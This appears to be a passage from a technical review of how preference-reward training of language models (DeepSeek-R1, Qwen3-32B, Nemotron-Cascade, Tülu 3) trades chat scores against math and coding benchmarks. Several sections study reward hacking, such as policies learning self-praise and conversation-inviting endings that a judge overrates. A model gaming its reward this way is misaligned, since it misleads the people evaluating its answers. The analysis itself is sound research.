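The number of steps is therefore the main limit on optimization against the reward model. R1 trained with preference rewards only for its last 400 steps. R1-Zero, a related model trained only on rule-based rewards, trained for 10,400 steps, 26 times as many. If each step still used 32 questions, as in the first stage, R1's last 400 steps covered 12,800 questions. Even if all of these were general prompts, they would be about a sixth of the 78,000 general prompts in the training set.

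### A rising reward and falling contest performance

In a supplementary section, Guo and colleagues plot the reward against performance on Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests. The reward rises during training while Codeforces performance falls. They present this as reward hacking.

The text gives the direction of the two trends but not the size of the loss or the step at which it began. It also doesn't specify the starting checkpoint, the mix of prompts or the model size. The team did its preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, so the curve may not describe R1 itself.

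The curve is stronger evidence that coding performance fell than that the model exploited the judge, because Codeforces scores don't measure whether the general answers improved as their reward rose. Showing exploitation would require ratings of those same answers from people or from a stronger judge, of the kind later used in an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B.

It isn't clear how the helpfulness reward would reduce programming skill. In the mixture that Guo and colleagues describe, test cases determine the reward for code, so the reward model can't favor programs that look good but don't work. Any damage would have to spread from the general prompts through the weights that all tasks share. This might happen through the chain of thought. The reward model scores only the summary, so careful reasoning on a general prompt raises the reward only if it improves the visible answer. If the policy learned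 to reason less carefully on those prompts, the habit could carry over to contest problems, which need long reasoning. Guo and colleagues don't test this idea.

Other parts of the mixture could also contribute to the programming loss. In a separate experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward for using one language left math performance about the same but slightly lowered the coding score. Since that reward applies to every prompt, it might cause some of the loss, rather than the helpfulness model. The explanation also depends on which prompts the run used. If they included programming problems, skill fell despite the test-case reward, which would suggest strong interference. If they were all general prompts, ordinary forgetting could explain the fall. Continuing one checkpoint with and without the helpfulness reward, and changing nothing else, would show how much of the loss that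 reward causes.

Balancing answer lengths did not prevent the divergence. It may have left the reward model with little bias toward length, but the model could still have given higher scores for formatting, tone or confident wording. If the loss came from forgetting, even an unbiased reward model might not have prevented it.

### Scores at each stage

The released model shows no such loss in math or code. The table includes R1-Zero for comparison, although it is a separate branch, not a stage of R1's training. AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled win rates.

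| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 (contest math) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (contest math) | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese contest math) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
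| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |

From Dev3 to R1, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 25.5 points and the Arena-Hard score by 16.7. The three math scores rose by 1.5 to 1.9 points and LiveCodeBench by 1.3. The Codeforces rating, the measure most like the one that fell in the supplementary curve, rose by 283 points. Scores rose on 15 of the paper's 18 objectively graded tests and fell on the other three. The only drop of more than 0.2 points was on C-SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge in Chinese, where the score fell from 66.9 to 63.7.

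Some of these gains are very small. The rise on AIME 2024 amounts to about half a problem out of 30, though the team averaged the results of 64 attempts at each problem. The version published in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), marks R1's math scores on AIME and MATH-500, and both its programming scores, as statistically significant, but it doesn't state which comparison the test refers to.

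The table doesn't show whether the 400 steps with preference rewards were harmless. The final stage began with 1,300 steps without them, and the paper gives no scores for the model at that point. For example, the Codeforces rating could have reached 2,100 by step 1,300 and then dropped to 2,029. The 400 steps didn't cause a net loss over the whole stage, but they may still have undone some of its earlier progress. Guo and colleagues also don't report results for other limits, such as 200 or 800 steps, so 400 may not be the best choice.

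Most of the gain on judge-scored tests probably came from the last 400 steps. The first reinforcement learning stage, which used only rule-based rewards, raised AlpacaEval 2 by 5.7 points and lowered Arena-Hard by 3.8. Another 1,300 steps of similar training seem unlikely to have produced gains of 25.5 and 16.7 points on the two tests.

It is harder to tell how much of the gain reflects better answers. The Arena-Hard result is less independent than the AlpacaEval 2 result, because DeepSeek-V3 produced the reward model's labels using Arena-Hard's judging prompt. GPT-4 Turbo graded the benchmark, but it had the same instructions. AlpacaEval 2 uses a different prompt, and R1 gained even more there. R1 also shared first place on Chatbot Arena on January 24, 2025, in a ranking of human votes adjusted for length and formatting. Dev3 didn't take part, so the votes support R1's overall quality but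 don't measure what the final stage added.

The largest gap between the two kinds of score appears before any preference reward is applied. Dev1 scored twice as high as R1-Zero on AlpacaEval 2 but 19 points lower on AIME and 30 points lower on CNMO. Guo and colleagues attribute Dev1's weaker reasoning to its small SFT dataset. Presentation probably explains part of its higher chat score, because the test judge saw only the final summary, and R1-Zero's summaries of reasoning problems contained just the answer. R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on CNMO and GPQA Diamond, but the helpfulness reward can't have caused that deficit because it was already present in Dev1.

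### Rewards in later DeepSeek models

Guo and colleagues call reinforcement learning an open problem for tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing. DeepSeek's later models take different approaches to this problem. The company's release list (DeepSeek, 2026) includes an updated R1 in May 2025, V3.1 in August, V3.2 in December, a preview of V4 in April 2026 and V4.1-Flash in September. DeepSeek stopped using the R1 name after the first update, and V3.2 and V4 can each reason at length or answer directly.

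*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a single stage of reinforcement learning that combines reasoning, tool use and general prompts and runs for thousands of steps. For general prompts, a generative reward model grades each answer against a rubric specific to that prompt. The description of this stage mentions no late start for general prompts like R1's. The team says that combining the training in one stage avoids the forgetting that often occurs when stages run in sequence. They also varied the strength of the KL penalty by subject and found that math sometimes benefits from a weak penalty or none.

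*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) abandons both the combined stage and the kind of reward model that R1 used. The team first trains more than ten specialist models, each with rewards suited to its own field. A single student model then writes its own answers and learns to match the specialists' probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the student, π<sub>E<sub>i</sub></sub> is one of the specialists, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is that specialist's weight. The report presents this method as a way to avoid the performance loss that mixed reinforcement learning often causes. If R1's programming loss came from interference between tasks, the new design should help, because the reward for general prompts no longer changes the programming specialist's parameters. It would help less with judge exploitation, because a specialist could still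 learn to produce answers that its judge overrates, and the student would then learn to do the same.

For tasks that a program can't check, V4's policy acts as its own judge. It grades answers against rubrics and is trained to judge as well as to answer. The team calls the scores highly robust and says the method needs only a small set of human annotations. Training the judge along with the policy could keep its scores accurate as the answers change, which R1's fixed reward model couldn't do. But a judge that shares the policy's weights probably shares its factual errors too, as in the self-rewarding experiments.

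## Qwen3-32B before and after general reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-R1's final stage combined preference rewards with rule-based rewards for math and code, which makes their effects hard to separate. Alibaba's Qwen team used a separate reinforcement learning stage for math and code when training Qwen3-32B, an open model that can reason at length or answer directly. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the model's scores after each stage. Over the last two stages, with reasoning switched on, its Arena-Hard score rose from 86.8 to 93.8, while its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 83.8% to 81.4% and its LiveCodeBench score fell from 68.4 to 65.7.

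The team noticed the loss and chose to accept it. But most of the math loss came when the team taught the model to answer without reasoning first, before using any preference reward.

### The stages and their rewards

Qwen3-32B went through four stages after pretraining:

1. SFT on long worked solutions to math, code, logic and science problems gave the model basic reasoning habits.
2. Reasoning reinforcement learning used GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, on 3,995 hard problems whose answers the team could verify.
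3. Thinking mode fusion, another round of SFT, taught the model to answer directly as well as after reasoning.
4. General reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions, using tools and answering open-ended questions.

Mode fusion lets a user choose between a thinking and a non-thinking mode by adding a short command to the prompt. To protect the model's reasoning during this stage, the team had the model from the reasoning stage write the thinking examples, and kept only answers that passed a filter. But the problems it answered came from the first SFT stage, not from the set chosen to be as hard as possible for reinforcement learning. The non-thinking examples ranged from coding and math to role-play and translation.

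General reinforcement learning used three kinds of reward. Rules checked requirements such as output format. For some other prompts, an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared the answer with a reference answer. For the remaining prompts, which had no reference answer, a reward model scored answers for qualities such as helpfulness and engagement.

Only this last kind of reward comes from an AI judging without an answer key, and that reward model was trained on human preferences. The team doesn't give the share of each kind. Changes during this stage combine the effects of all three, so a drop in math can't be attributed to the reward model alone.

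### Thinking mode, stage by stage

| Test, thinking mode | After reasoning RL | After mode fusion | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (judge-scored) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| AIME 2024 (contest math) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
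| LiveBench (mixed tasks with known answers) | 68.6 | 70.9 | 74.9 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| BFCL (tool use) | 69.0 | 68.4 | 70.3 |

Qwen3-32B lost 2.4 points on AIME, 1.9 during mode fusion and 0.5 during general reinforcement learning. On LiveCodeBench, it lost 1.2 points during fusion and 1.5 afterwards. More than a third of its Arena-Hard gain also came during fusion. Because fusion uses only SFT, the chat score rose and the math score fell before the reward model had any influence.

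Some objectively graded scores also rose during general reinforcement learning, with LiveBench gaining 4.0 points and IFEval 6.6. These gains are partly what the training aimed for, since this stage directly rewarded instruction following. The team's list of target capabilities doesn't include contest math or hard programming problems. This pattern fits a model that improved at the tasks it was trained on and got slightly worse at others.

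Arena-Hard scores seem to depend very little on the kind of reasoning that AIME requires. After mode fusion, the model scored 89.4 on Arena-Hard in thinking mode and 88.5 in non-thinking mode, while its AIME scores in the two modes differed by 53 points. A judge-scored gain on Arena-Hard can therefore occur alongside almost any change in contest math performance.

### How much of the AIME loss could be chance

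The team sampled 64 answers to each of the 30 AIME problems and averaged the results. That makes 1,920 attempts, and a drop of half a point is about ten more wrong answers. If *p* is the model's accuracy, the standard error from random sampling is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{30 \times 64}}$$

With *p* near 0.82, this is about 0.9 points for one score. The 95% margin for the difference between two scores is about 2.4 points, about the same as the AIME loss.

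The true margin is probably smaller, because the formula reaches its maximum only when every problem is equally hard. If the model always solved 20 of the problems and solved the other ten about half the time, the margin would be about 1.8 points. The total loss would then be unlikely to be due to chance alone, the loss during fusion would be borderline, and the 0.5-point loss during general reinforcement learning would still be well within the noise.

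Repeated sampling also can't make up for the small number of problems. If the model went from always solving one problem to solving it 28% of the time, that change alone would produce the entire 2.4-point drop. The LiveCodeBench result makes a real loss more plausible, because it tests a different skill and the score fell by a similar amount, with drops in both stages. The team doesn't say how many attempts the LiveCodeBench scores are based on, so the same calculation isn't possible there. The team also reports only one training run.

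The team's largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, went through the same four stages, and its AIME 2024 score does not seem to have dropped. It reached 85.1 during reasoning reinforcement learning, and the finished model scored 85.7. The first figure comes from monitoring during training, so the two may not be strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that the last two stages necessarily lower contest math scores.

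### Gains without thinking

In non-thinking mode, general reinforcement learning raised the AIME score.

| Test, non-thinking mode | After mode fusion | After general RL |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 88.5 | 92.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.4 | 54.6 |
| MMLU-Redux | 86.7 | 85.7 |
| LiveBench | 57.1 | 59.8 |
| IFEval | 78.4 | 83.2 |

Both modes use the same weights, so if the final stage had erased mathematical knowledge, the non-thinking score should have fallen too. Instead it rose by 2.5 points. That rise calls for the same caution as the fall in thinking mode, because the same calculation shows that the margin could be as large as 2.9 points. But GPQA Diamond also rose by about four points in non-thinking mode, and LiveCodeBench stayed about the same.

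One possible reason is that the model reasoned more in its direct answers. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on AIME 2024 in non-thinking mode. Its answers averaged 4,062 tokens, compared with 1,729 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a thinking mode. Qwen3-8B's answers also contained the word "wait" 646 times, a typical sign that a model is checking its reasoning. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) also found incomplete separation between thinking and non-thinking modes in other comparisons, where direct answers were longer than those of a purely instruction-tuned model.

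If general reinforcement learning made Qwen3-32B's direct answers more like its reasoning, the AIME score could rise without any new mathematical ability. The thinking-mode loss could have occurred because the model came to think more briefly after fusion and missed hard problems it could still solve with longer reasoning. The Qwen team found that the 235B model's scores on math, coding and science improved steadily with more thinking tokens. Answer lengths at each stage would test both ideas, but the published comparison has only scores.

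### The team's explanation and its decision

The Qwen team conjectured that training on a broader range of general tasks had weakened the model's specialized ability to solve complex problems. It gave this same explanation for both mode fusion and general reinforcement learning, and wrote that it chose "to accept this performance trade-off" for the sake of versatility.

Developers rarely publish such a loss and describe it as a choice. The decision was easy to defend because the final model gained 12 points on IFEval and six on LiveBench over the two stages, and it still beat QwQ-32B, the team's previous reasoning model of the same size, by about two points on AIME 2024 and three on LiveCodeBench.

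The conjecture is plausible, but the team didn't test it. "Broader training" covers at least three changes: new SFT data, a second answering mode, and a new set of rewards. A run that skipped mode fusion and went straight from reasoning to general reinforcement learning would show whether the second mode was responsible. Repeating the final stage without the reward model would show what the preference rewards contributed.

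Junyang Lin, Qwen's technical lead until March 2026, put more weight on the conflict between modes in an essay published later that month, *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*. Customers want direct answers to be short, quick and consistent in format, whereas a reasoning model should spend more tokens on hard problems and explore alternatives. Lin argued that unless the data is chosen very carefully, training one model for both usually makes it "mediocre in both directions", with bloated or indecisive reasoning. He wrote that the team "did not get everything right" in balancing merging the two modes against the quality and diversity of the data.

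Lin's account fits the AIME scores better than a theory based on preference rewards does, because most of the drop occurred during fusion. It fits the LiveCodeBench scores less well, unless the conflict continued into general reinforcement learning, which trained both modes. Lin doesn't discuss the scores at each stage, so this is an inference from his general argument.

Other work suggests that the method of merging matters. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model made by averaging the weights of an instruction-tuned version and a reasoning version. The merged model sometimes mixed the two modes, which lowered the quality of its answers and left some reasoning blocks unclosed. Further training on examples of both modes greatly reduced the format errors, and the developers report that the model could then switch modes without losing performance.

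### Separate models and a return to merging

In July 2025 the Qwen team dropped the combined design. In an announcement quoted by VentureBeat, the team said it would train the two kinds of model separately to "get the best quality possible". The team cited discussions with users and didn't mention the lost math and coding points. Lin also cited demand from many customers for cheap, fast direct answers for bulk work.

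Qwen's release list shows separate versions in three sizes, 235B, 30B and 4B. The team never rereleased Qwen3-32B this way, so there is no direct test of whether separation would have restored its lost points. The closest comparison from Qwen is for the 235B model.

| Test | Combined 235B model, thinking mode | Thinking-only 235B model, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 81.5 | 92.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, newer problems | 55.7 | 74.1 |
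| OJBench (programming contests) | 25.6 | 32.5 |
| IFEval | 83.4 | 87.8 |
| Arena-Hard v2, GPT-4.1 as judge | 61.5 | 79.7 |

Math, programming and judge-scored results all improved, and by far more than Qwen3-32B had lost. But dropping the second mode was only one of several changes. The team spent three more months improving the model's reasoning, and the new model thinks for longer. It also had up to 81,920 tokens for each hard problem, while the older model's AIME score matches the one published in May, when the limit was 38,912. The comparison shows that a better chat score didn't require worse math, but not how much of the improvement came from dropping the second mode.

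The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) covers later models that also handle images and have separate thinking and non-thinking versions. The 32B thinking version more than recovered the earlier loss in math, scoring 83.7 on AIME 2025, compared with 72.9 for Qwen3-32B. It also scored higher on Arena-Hard v2, with 60.5 compared with 50.3. However, contest programming fell further, from 24.1 to 20.0 on OJBench.

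This model's training also ended with general reinforcement learning. Its described rewards include rules and judges that compare answers with a reference, but no reward model that scores answers without a reference. Leaving out that kind of reward model might have helped protect math performance, though the new training data could equally explain the difference.

The team then returned to a combined design with Qwen3.5, which, according to SemiAnalysis, puts thinking and non-thinking behavior in one model. Qwen (2026) released the first Qwen3.5 model on February 16, 2026, and a 27B version eight days later. Qwen reports that the new family outperforms Qwen3-VL on reasoning and coding, which is evidence against the idea that merging the modes must make a model worse at either. But Qwen3.5's new architecture and more extensive reinforcement learning could explain those gains, and comparing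 finished models doesn't show whether its math scores fell during the final stage of training, as Qwen3-32B's did.

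## Training runs in which both kinds of score held or rose

Qwen3-32B's contest math scores fell over its last two training stages, but NVIDIA raised the math scores of smaller models in the same family. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes training Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base against a preference reward model, a stage that raised Arena-Hard scores by 16 to 20 points. Math and programming scores also rose, although the developers had removed all math and contest programming prompts. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions, fell by 14 to 21 points but recovered in the next stage.

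In other runs, the score for the skill also fell during training but ended no lower than it started. The scores after each stage are therefore better evidence about a tradeoff than the first and last scores alone.

### Nemotron-Cascade, one reward at a time

Wang and colleagues began with SFT on answers that came largely from DeepSeek models. They then ran five stages of reinforcement learning, each with its own kind of task and reward. They scored responses to general prompts with a reward model, instruction following with rules, math with an answer key, programs with test cases, and software repairs by comparison with a known fix.

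The reward model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 82,000 pairs, a little over half of them labeled by people. For the rest, the developers had the weaker of two models answer the real prompt and the stronger one answer a slightly off-topic version, then marked the weaker model's answer as preferred. The more polished answer in these pairs is probably often the wrong choice, which should make the reward model less likely to favor an answer for its polish.

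The table follows the 8B model, which can think at length or answer directly. The IFEval scores are for direct answers, and the other scores are for thinking mode.

| Test | SFT | Preference reward | Instruction rules | Math | Code | Software repair (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (judge-scored) | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| IFEval | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 | 92.1 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
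| AIME 2025 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 81.9 | 80.5 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 71.5 | 71.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 63.5 | 66.8 | 66.1 | 65.7 | 67.4 | 66.5 |

Taken alone, the 2.2-point AIME gain from the preference stage could be chance. But the team trained three models this way, and all three improved on both the 2024 and the 2025 exams. The 10.5-point rise on LiveCodeBench is nearly 50 of its 454 problems, far too many to be chance.

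Rewarding pleasant answers also improved programming, which is surprising. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to less rambling and repetition. During the preference stage they cut answers off at 12,000 tokens, and the reward model usually gave unfinished answers a low score. SFT models of this size had left 15% to 20% of their AIME answers unfinished within 32,000 tokens. The benchmark runs allowed 64,000 tokens, so the problem would have been smaller there, but some of the gain may still come from finishing more answers rather than solving harder problems. That is a real improvement for users, but it also means that the starting model had an obvious fault, and one reward could raise both kinds of score by fixing it.

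The developers left math out of the preference stage because they trusted the reward model less than an answer key. In an early experiment that kept the math prompts, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell by 2%, so adding math data can hurt accuracy when a reward model grades the answers.

The preference stage ran for about 800 steps, twice as many as DeepSeek-R1 spent on preference rewards, with no KL penalty. It also trained the 8B model in both modes at once, which might have caused the conflict that Lin blamed for weak hybrid models. After this stage, a thinking-only version of the 8B model scored 75.1 on AIME 2025, and the two-mode version scored 75.0. So adding a second mode doesn't always reduce math ability, though these models are much smaller than Qwen3-32B.

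### Why instruction following fell

IFEval prompts include constraints such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward model rewarded qualities people like even when they conflicted with such constraints, and that the preference prompts were similar enough to IFEval's for the effect to carry over.

Rewarding only the constraints caused the opposite problem. A bad summary still earns full marks for staying under 300 words, and in early experiments this kind of reward lowered Arena-Hard. For the thinking-only models, the developers combined the two signals:

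$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(z_i) & \text{if answer } i \text{ meets every constraint} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is the reward model's score for the answer, measured in standard deviations from the average of its group. An answer that meets the constraints earns 1.27 if its score is one standard deviation below average, 1.5 if it is average, and 1.73 if it is one above. An answer that breaks a constraint earns nothing, so the model can't make up for a broken constraint with higher quality.

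For the two-mode model, the team applied the constraint rewards to direct answers only. Arena-Hard scores still fell by 2 to 4 points across the three models at this stage, a small drop compared with the gains of 25 to 40 points on IFEval.

### Reasoning before a chat answer

A separate group, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), found much the same pattern with smaller reward models in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to plan at length before answering everyday requests. They started with SFT on about 6,000 answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with a written-out plan, then used GRPO on about 7,500 real user prompts. During GRPO, Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, scored only the final answer.

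The table shows the runs that started from released chat models. GPT-4o judged AlpacaEval 2.

| Model and stage | AlpacaEval 2 LC win rate | MATH-500 (contest math) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as released | 32.1 | 45.2 | 75.6 |
| After SFT | 34.5 | 40.6 | 72.3 |
| After preference reward | 58.7 | 45.2 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, as released | 37.1 | 74.6 | 71.5 |
| After SFT | 33.7 | 62.6 | 66.4 |
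| After preference reward | 50.5 | 65.0 | 60.1 |

SFT caused all of Qwen2.5's math loss, and the preference reward recovered a little of it. The first and last rows alone suggest a clear tradeoff, since they show a gain of 13 points in chat and a loss of almost 10 in math. They also show no change in Llama's math score, which fell by 4.6 points and then rose by the same amount.

Bhaskar and colleagues ran this GRPO stage on eight SFT models, half of which answered without planning. MATH-500 scores rose in all eight, by 0.6 to 21.8 points, but IFEval scores fell in seven. They argue that IFEval fell because a preference model can't easily detect whether an answer obeys an instruction such as avoiding commas, so training has no reliable signal. Nemotron-Cascade had a similar result. Math scores held up in both projects even though the preference reward never checked math, while exact instruction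 following got worse.

Scores on knowledge tests held up less reliably. The paper states that a strong reward model can maintain performance outside chat, and with the original Skywork model, Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.7 on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, compared with 61.1 after SFT. With a newer and stronger Skywork model, chat scores were higher but MMLU-Redux dropped to 47.7, which counts as a loss whatever the cause. Scores on PopQA, a test of factual recall, rose in the same run, so the model may have lost the habit of answering multiple-choice questions in the expected form more than it lost knowledge.

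Some of the chat gain may also come from exploiting the judge. After the preference stage, the share of answers that ended by inviting more conversation rose by 23 percentage points, and the share that praised themselves, for example as "comprehensive", rose by 22. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, people preferred the planning model 62% of the time over one trained the same way without planning. This is evidence that planning helps, but the comparison didn't include the model from before the preference stage, so it can't show how much of the gain people would notice.

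### A math loss in the middle of Tülu 3

The Allen Institute for AI trained its Tülu 3 models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as math problems and precise instructions. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) built the DPO pairs by having GPT-4o judge the SFT model's answers against those of other models. The largest version starts from Llama 3.1 405B.

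| Tülu 3 405B | After SFT | After DPO | After checkable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 LC win rate | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| MMLU | 84.4 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| IFEval | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 93.3 | 93.9 | 92.9 |
| Safety, average of six tests | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

The finished model beats the SFT model by 21 points in chat and 3.9 on MATH, but scores slightly lower on safety, HumanEval+ and PopQA, by a point or less on each. The DPO step alone lowered the MATH score by 3.5 points and raised the chat score by 19. MATH has 5,000 test problems, so a drop of that size is unlikely to be chance. GSM8K rose slightly at the same step, which suggests that the drop was limited to harder problems, or to how the model wrote out its answers to them.

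IFEval scores rose during DPO, unlike in the other two projects. Lambert and colleagues included a preference dataset made specifically for precise instruction following. A preference reward can evidently improve this skill when the preference pairs cover it.

Tülu 3 is the clearest example of a later training stage masking an earlier loss. Training with checkable rewards added 7.4 points on MATH, more than twice the loss from DPO. Without a run that skips DPO, we can't tell whether the final score would have been higher without it.

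### The comparison on 13 benchmarks

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into Alignment*, reached an apparently stronger conclusion, that preference training improves mathematical problem solving. They trained versions of Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with DPO, KTO, IPO and CPO (which adds an SFT term and drops the reference model). They started from an SFT model, the pretrained model and the released chat model.

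The results for the chat model give the claim little support.

| Mistral 7B Instruct | MT-Bench | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.47 | 37.7 | 61.0 | 49.5 |
| DPO | 7.51 | 33.6 | 61.6 | 68.2 |
| KTO | 7.51 | 38.3 | 61.7 | 67.0 |
| IPO | 7.60 | 38.1 | 60.7 | 67.0 |
| CPO | 7.08 | 38.5 | 60.5 | 63.9 |

The three gains on GSM8K are all below one point, or at most 11 of about 1,300 problems, while DPO's loss of 4.1 points is just large enough to distinguish from noise. The chat scores also barely changed. The best rose by 0.13 on a ten-point scale, so three of these runs provide little evidence on whether a large chat gain lowers math scores. Only TruthfulQA clearly improved.

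The baseline appears to be the chat model after further SFT on UltraChat, whereas the preference methods started from the chat model itself. Meng and colleagues measured 40.5% on GSM8K for Mistral 7B Instruct before any preference training. If the two evaluations are comparable, all four methods lowered the chat model's score.

Saeidi and colleagues put more weight on KTO's GSM8K result in the standard setting, where preference training follows SFT. That result agrees with Meng and colleagues' result for KTO on a Mistral model trained on the same two datasets. But all four methods lowered MMLU scores by 1.0 to 1.8 points in this setting.

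Several differences could explain why these runs avoided a loss like the one in the released Llama 3 SimPO model. Mistral 7B Instruct initially solved only about 40% of the GSM8K problems, far fewer than Llama 3, so its score had less room to fall. Saeidi and colleagues used ready-made answer pairs, while the Llama 3 run used the model's own answers. Saeidi and colleagues also found that MT-Bench scores peaked with 1,000 to 10,000 of the 63,000 training pairs. If most of the chat gain comes that early, stopping there would preserve it while changing the model far less.

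### Mixing checkable tasks into the reward

Nemotron-Cascade and Tülu 3 used checkable rewards after preference training. Bhaskar and colleagues also tried checkable rewards alongside preference training, in a controlled comparison on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the same SFT model for 120 steps on chat prompts, on math problems with an answer key, or on batches that alternated between the two. WildBench scores a model's answers to real user requests from −100 to 100 by comparing them with GPT-4's answers, using a checklist for each request.

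| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 LC win rate | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Chat only | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| Chat and math | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |
| Math only | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |

The mixed run got nearly all of the math gain and most of the WildBench gain, but only two fifths of the AlpacaEval gain. It spent only half its steps on chat, which may explain part of the AlpacaEval shortfall. In another of the group's experiments, a model trained with half the usual number of chat prompts and no math still reached 48.5 on AlpacaEval 2. If that run also made a single pass through its data, halving the chat training accounts for about 4 of the 13 missing points. The other 9 or so may reflect a conflict between the rewards, or features of the answers that the AlpacaEval judge overrates and math training discourages. WildBench's checklists leave less room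 for such features, and the shortfall there was much smaller.

### Changing the order and distilling from earlier checkpoints

Wang and colleagues ordered their training stages from general to specialized, so that broad preference training couldn't overwrite math and code skills learned later. They had first tried math and code before the preference reward, but found that starting math training from the preference-trained model gave better results in fewer steps. They also report that putting the instruction rules before the preference reward worked much worse.

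For NVIDIA's next model, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, moved training on the instruction rules to the start, because their new preference stage had a negligible effect on instruction following. The new reward model was a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model that reasons about two answers before scoring them. The preference stage was also gentler, with about 30 steps and a KL penalty. Accuracy on IFBench, a harder test similar to IFEval, was 83.1% after the instruction stage and 82.9% in the finished model, with no further instruction training after the preference stage. Yang and colleagues conclude that the best order of stages depends on the model's behavior.

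They still saw scores drift between stages. Preference training could cost some instruction following, and some training on checkable rewards shortened the model's reasoning and hurt math. Their remedy resembles the distillation in DeepSeek-V4. They saved the best checkpoint for each kind of task and used it as a teacher. The model writes an answer, and each token *y<sub>t</sub>* gets its own reward:

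$$a_t = \log \pi_E(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

Here *s<sub>t</sub>* is the prompt and the answer so far, π<sub>E</sub> is the teacher, and π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training. If the teacher gives a token a 60% chance and the model gives it 30%, the reward is 0.69 and training makes the token more likely. When both give it the same chance, the reward is zero.

The math teacher was the model's SFT checkpoint, from before any reinforcement learning. Distillation on math prompts alone raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0 in 30 steps, back to the teacher's level. Training between that checkpoint and distillation had apparently lowered the score by about two points. Distillation from all the teachers raised the score on Arena-Hard v2's difficult prompts from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, whereas ordinary preference training reached 80.7 in 160 steps.

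The finished model, which uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, scored 83.5 on Arena-Hard v2 and 92.4 on AIME 2025. NVIDIA's earlier Nemotron-3-Nano, trained from the same base model, scored 67.7 and 89.1. The newer model also had much better SFT data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ordering or the distillation.

### Averaging the weights

A cheaper way to use an old checkpoint is to average its weights with those of the trained model:

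$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Every parameter moves to a point between its old and new values. An α of 0 gives the original model, and an α of 1 gives the trained one. Developers can test several values of α without more training and keep the one with the best balance of scores.

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared plain averaging of a model's weights from before and after RLHF with a wide range of other methods on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. They measured each method's gain in reward and its losses in reading comprehension, common-sense questions and translation. Averaging gave a better balance between the two than the other methods.

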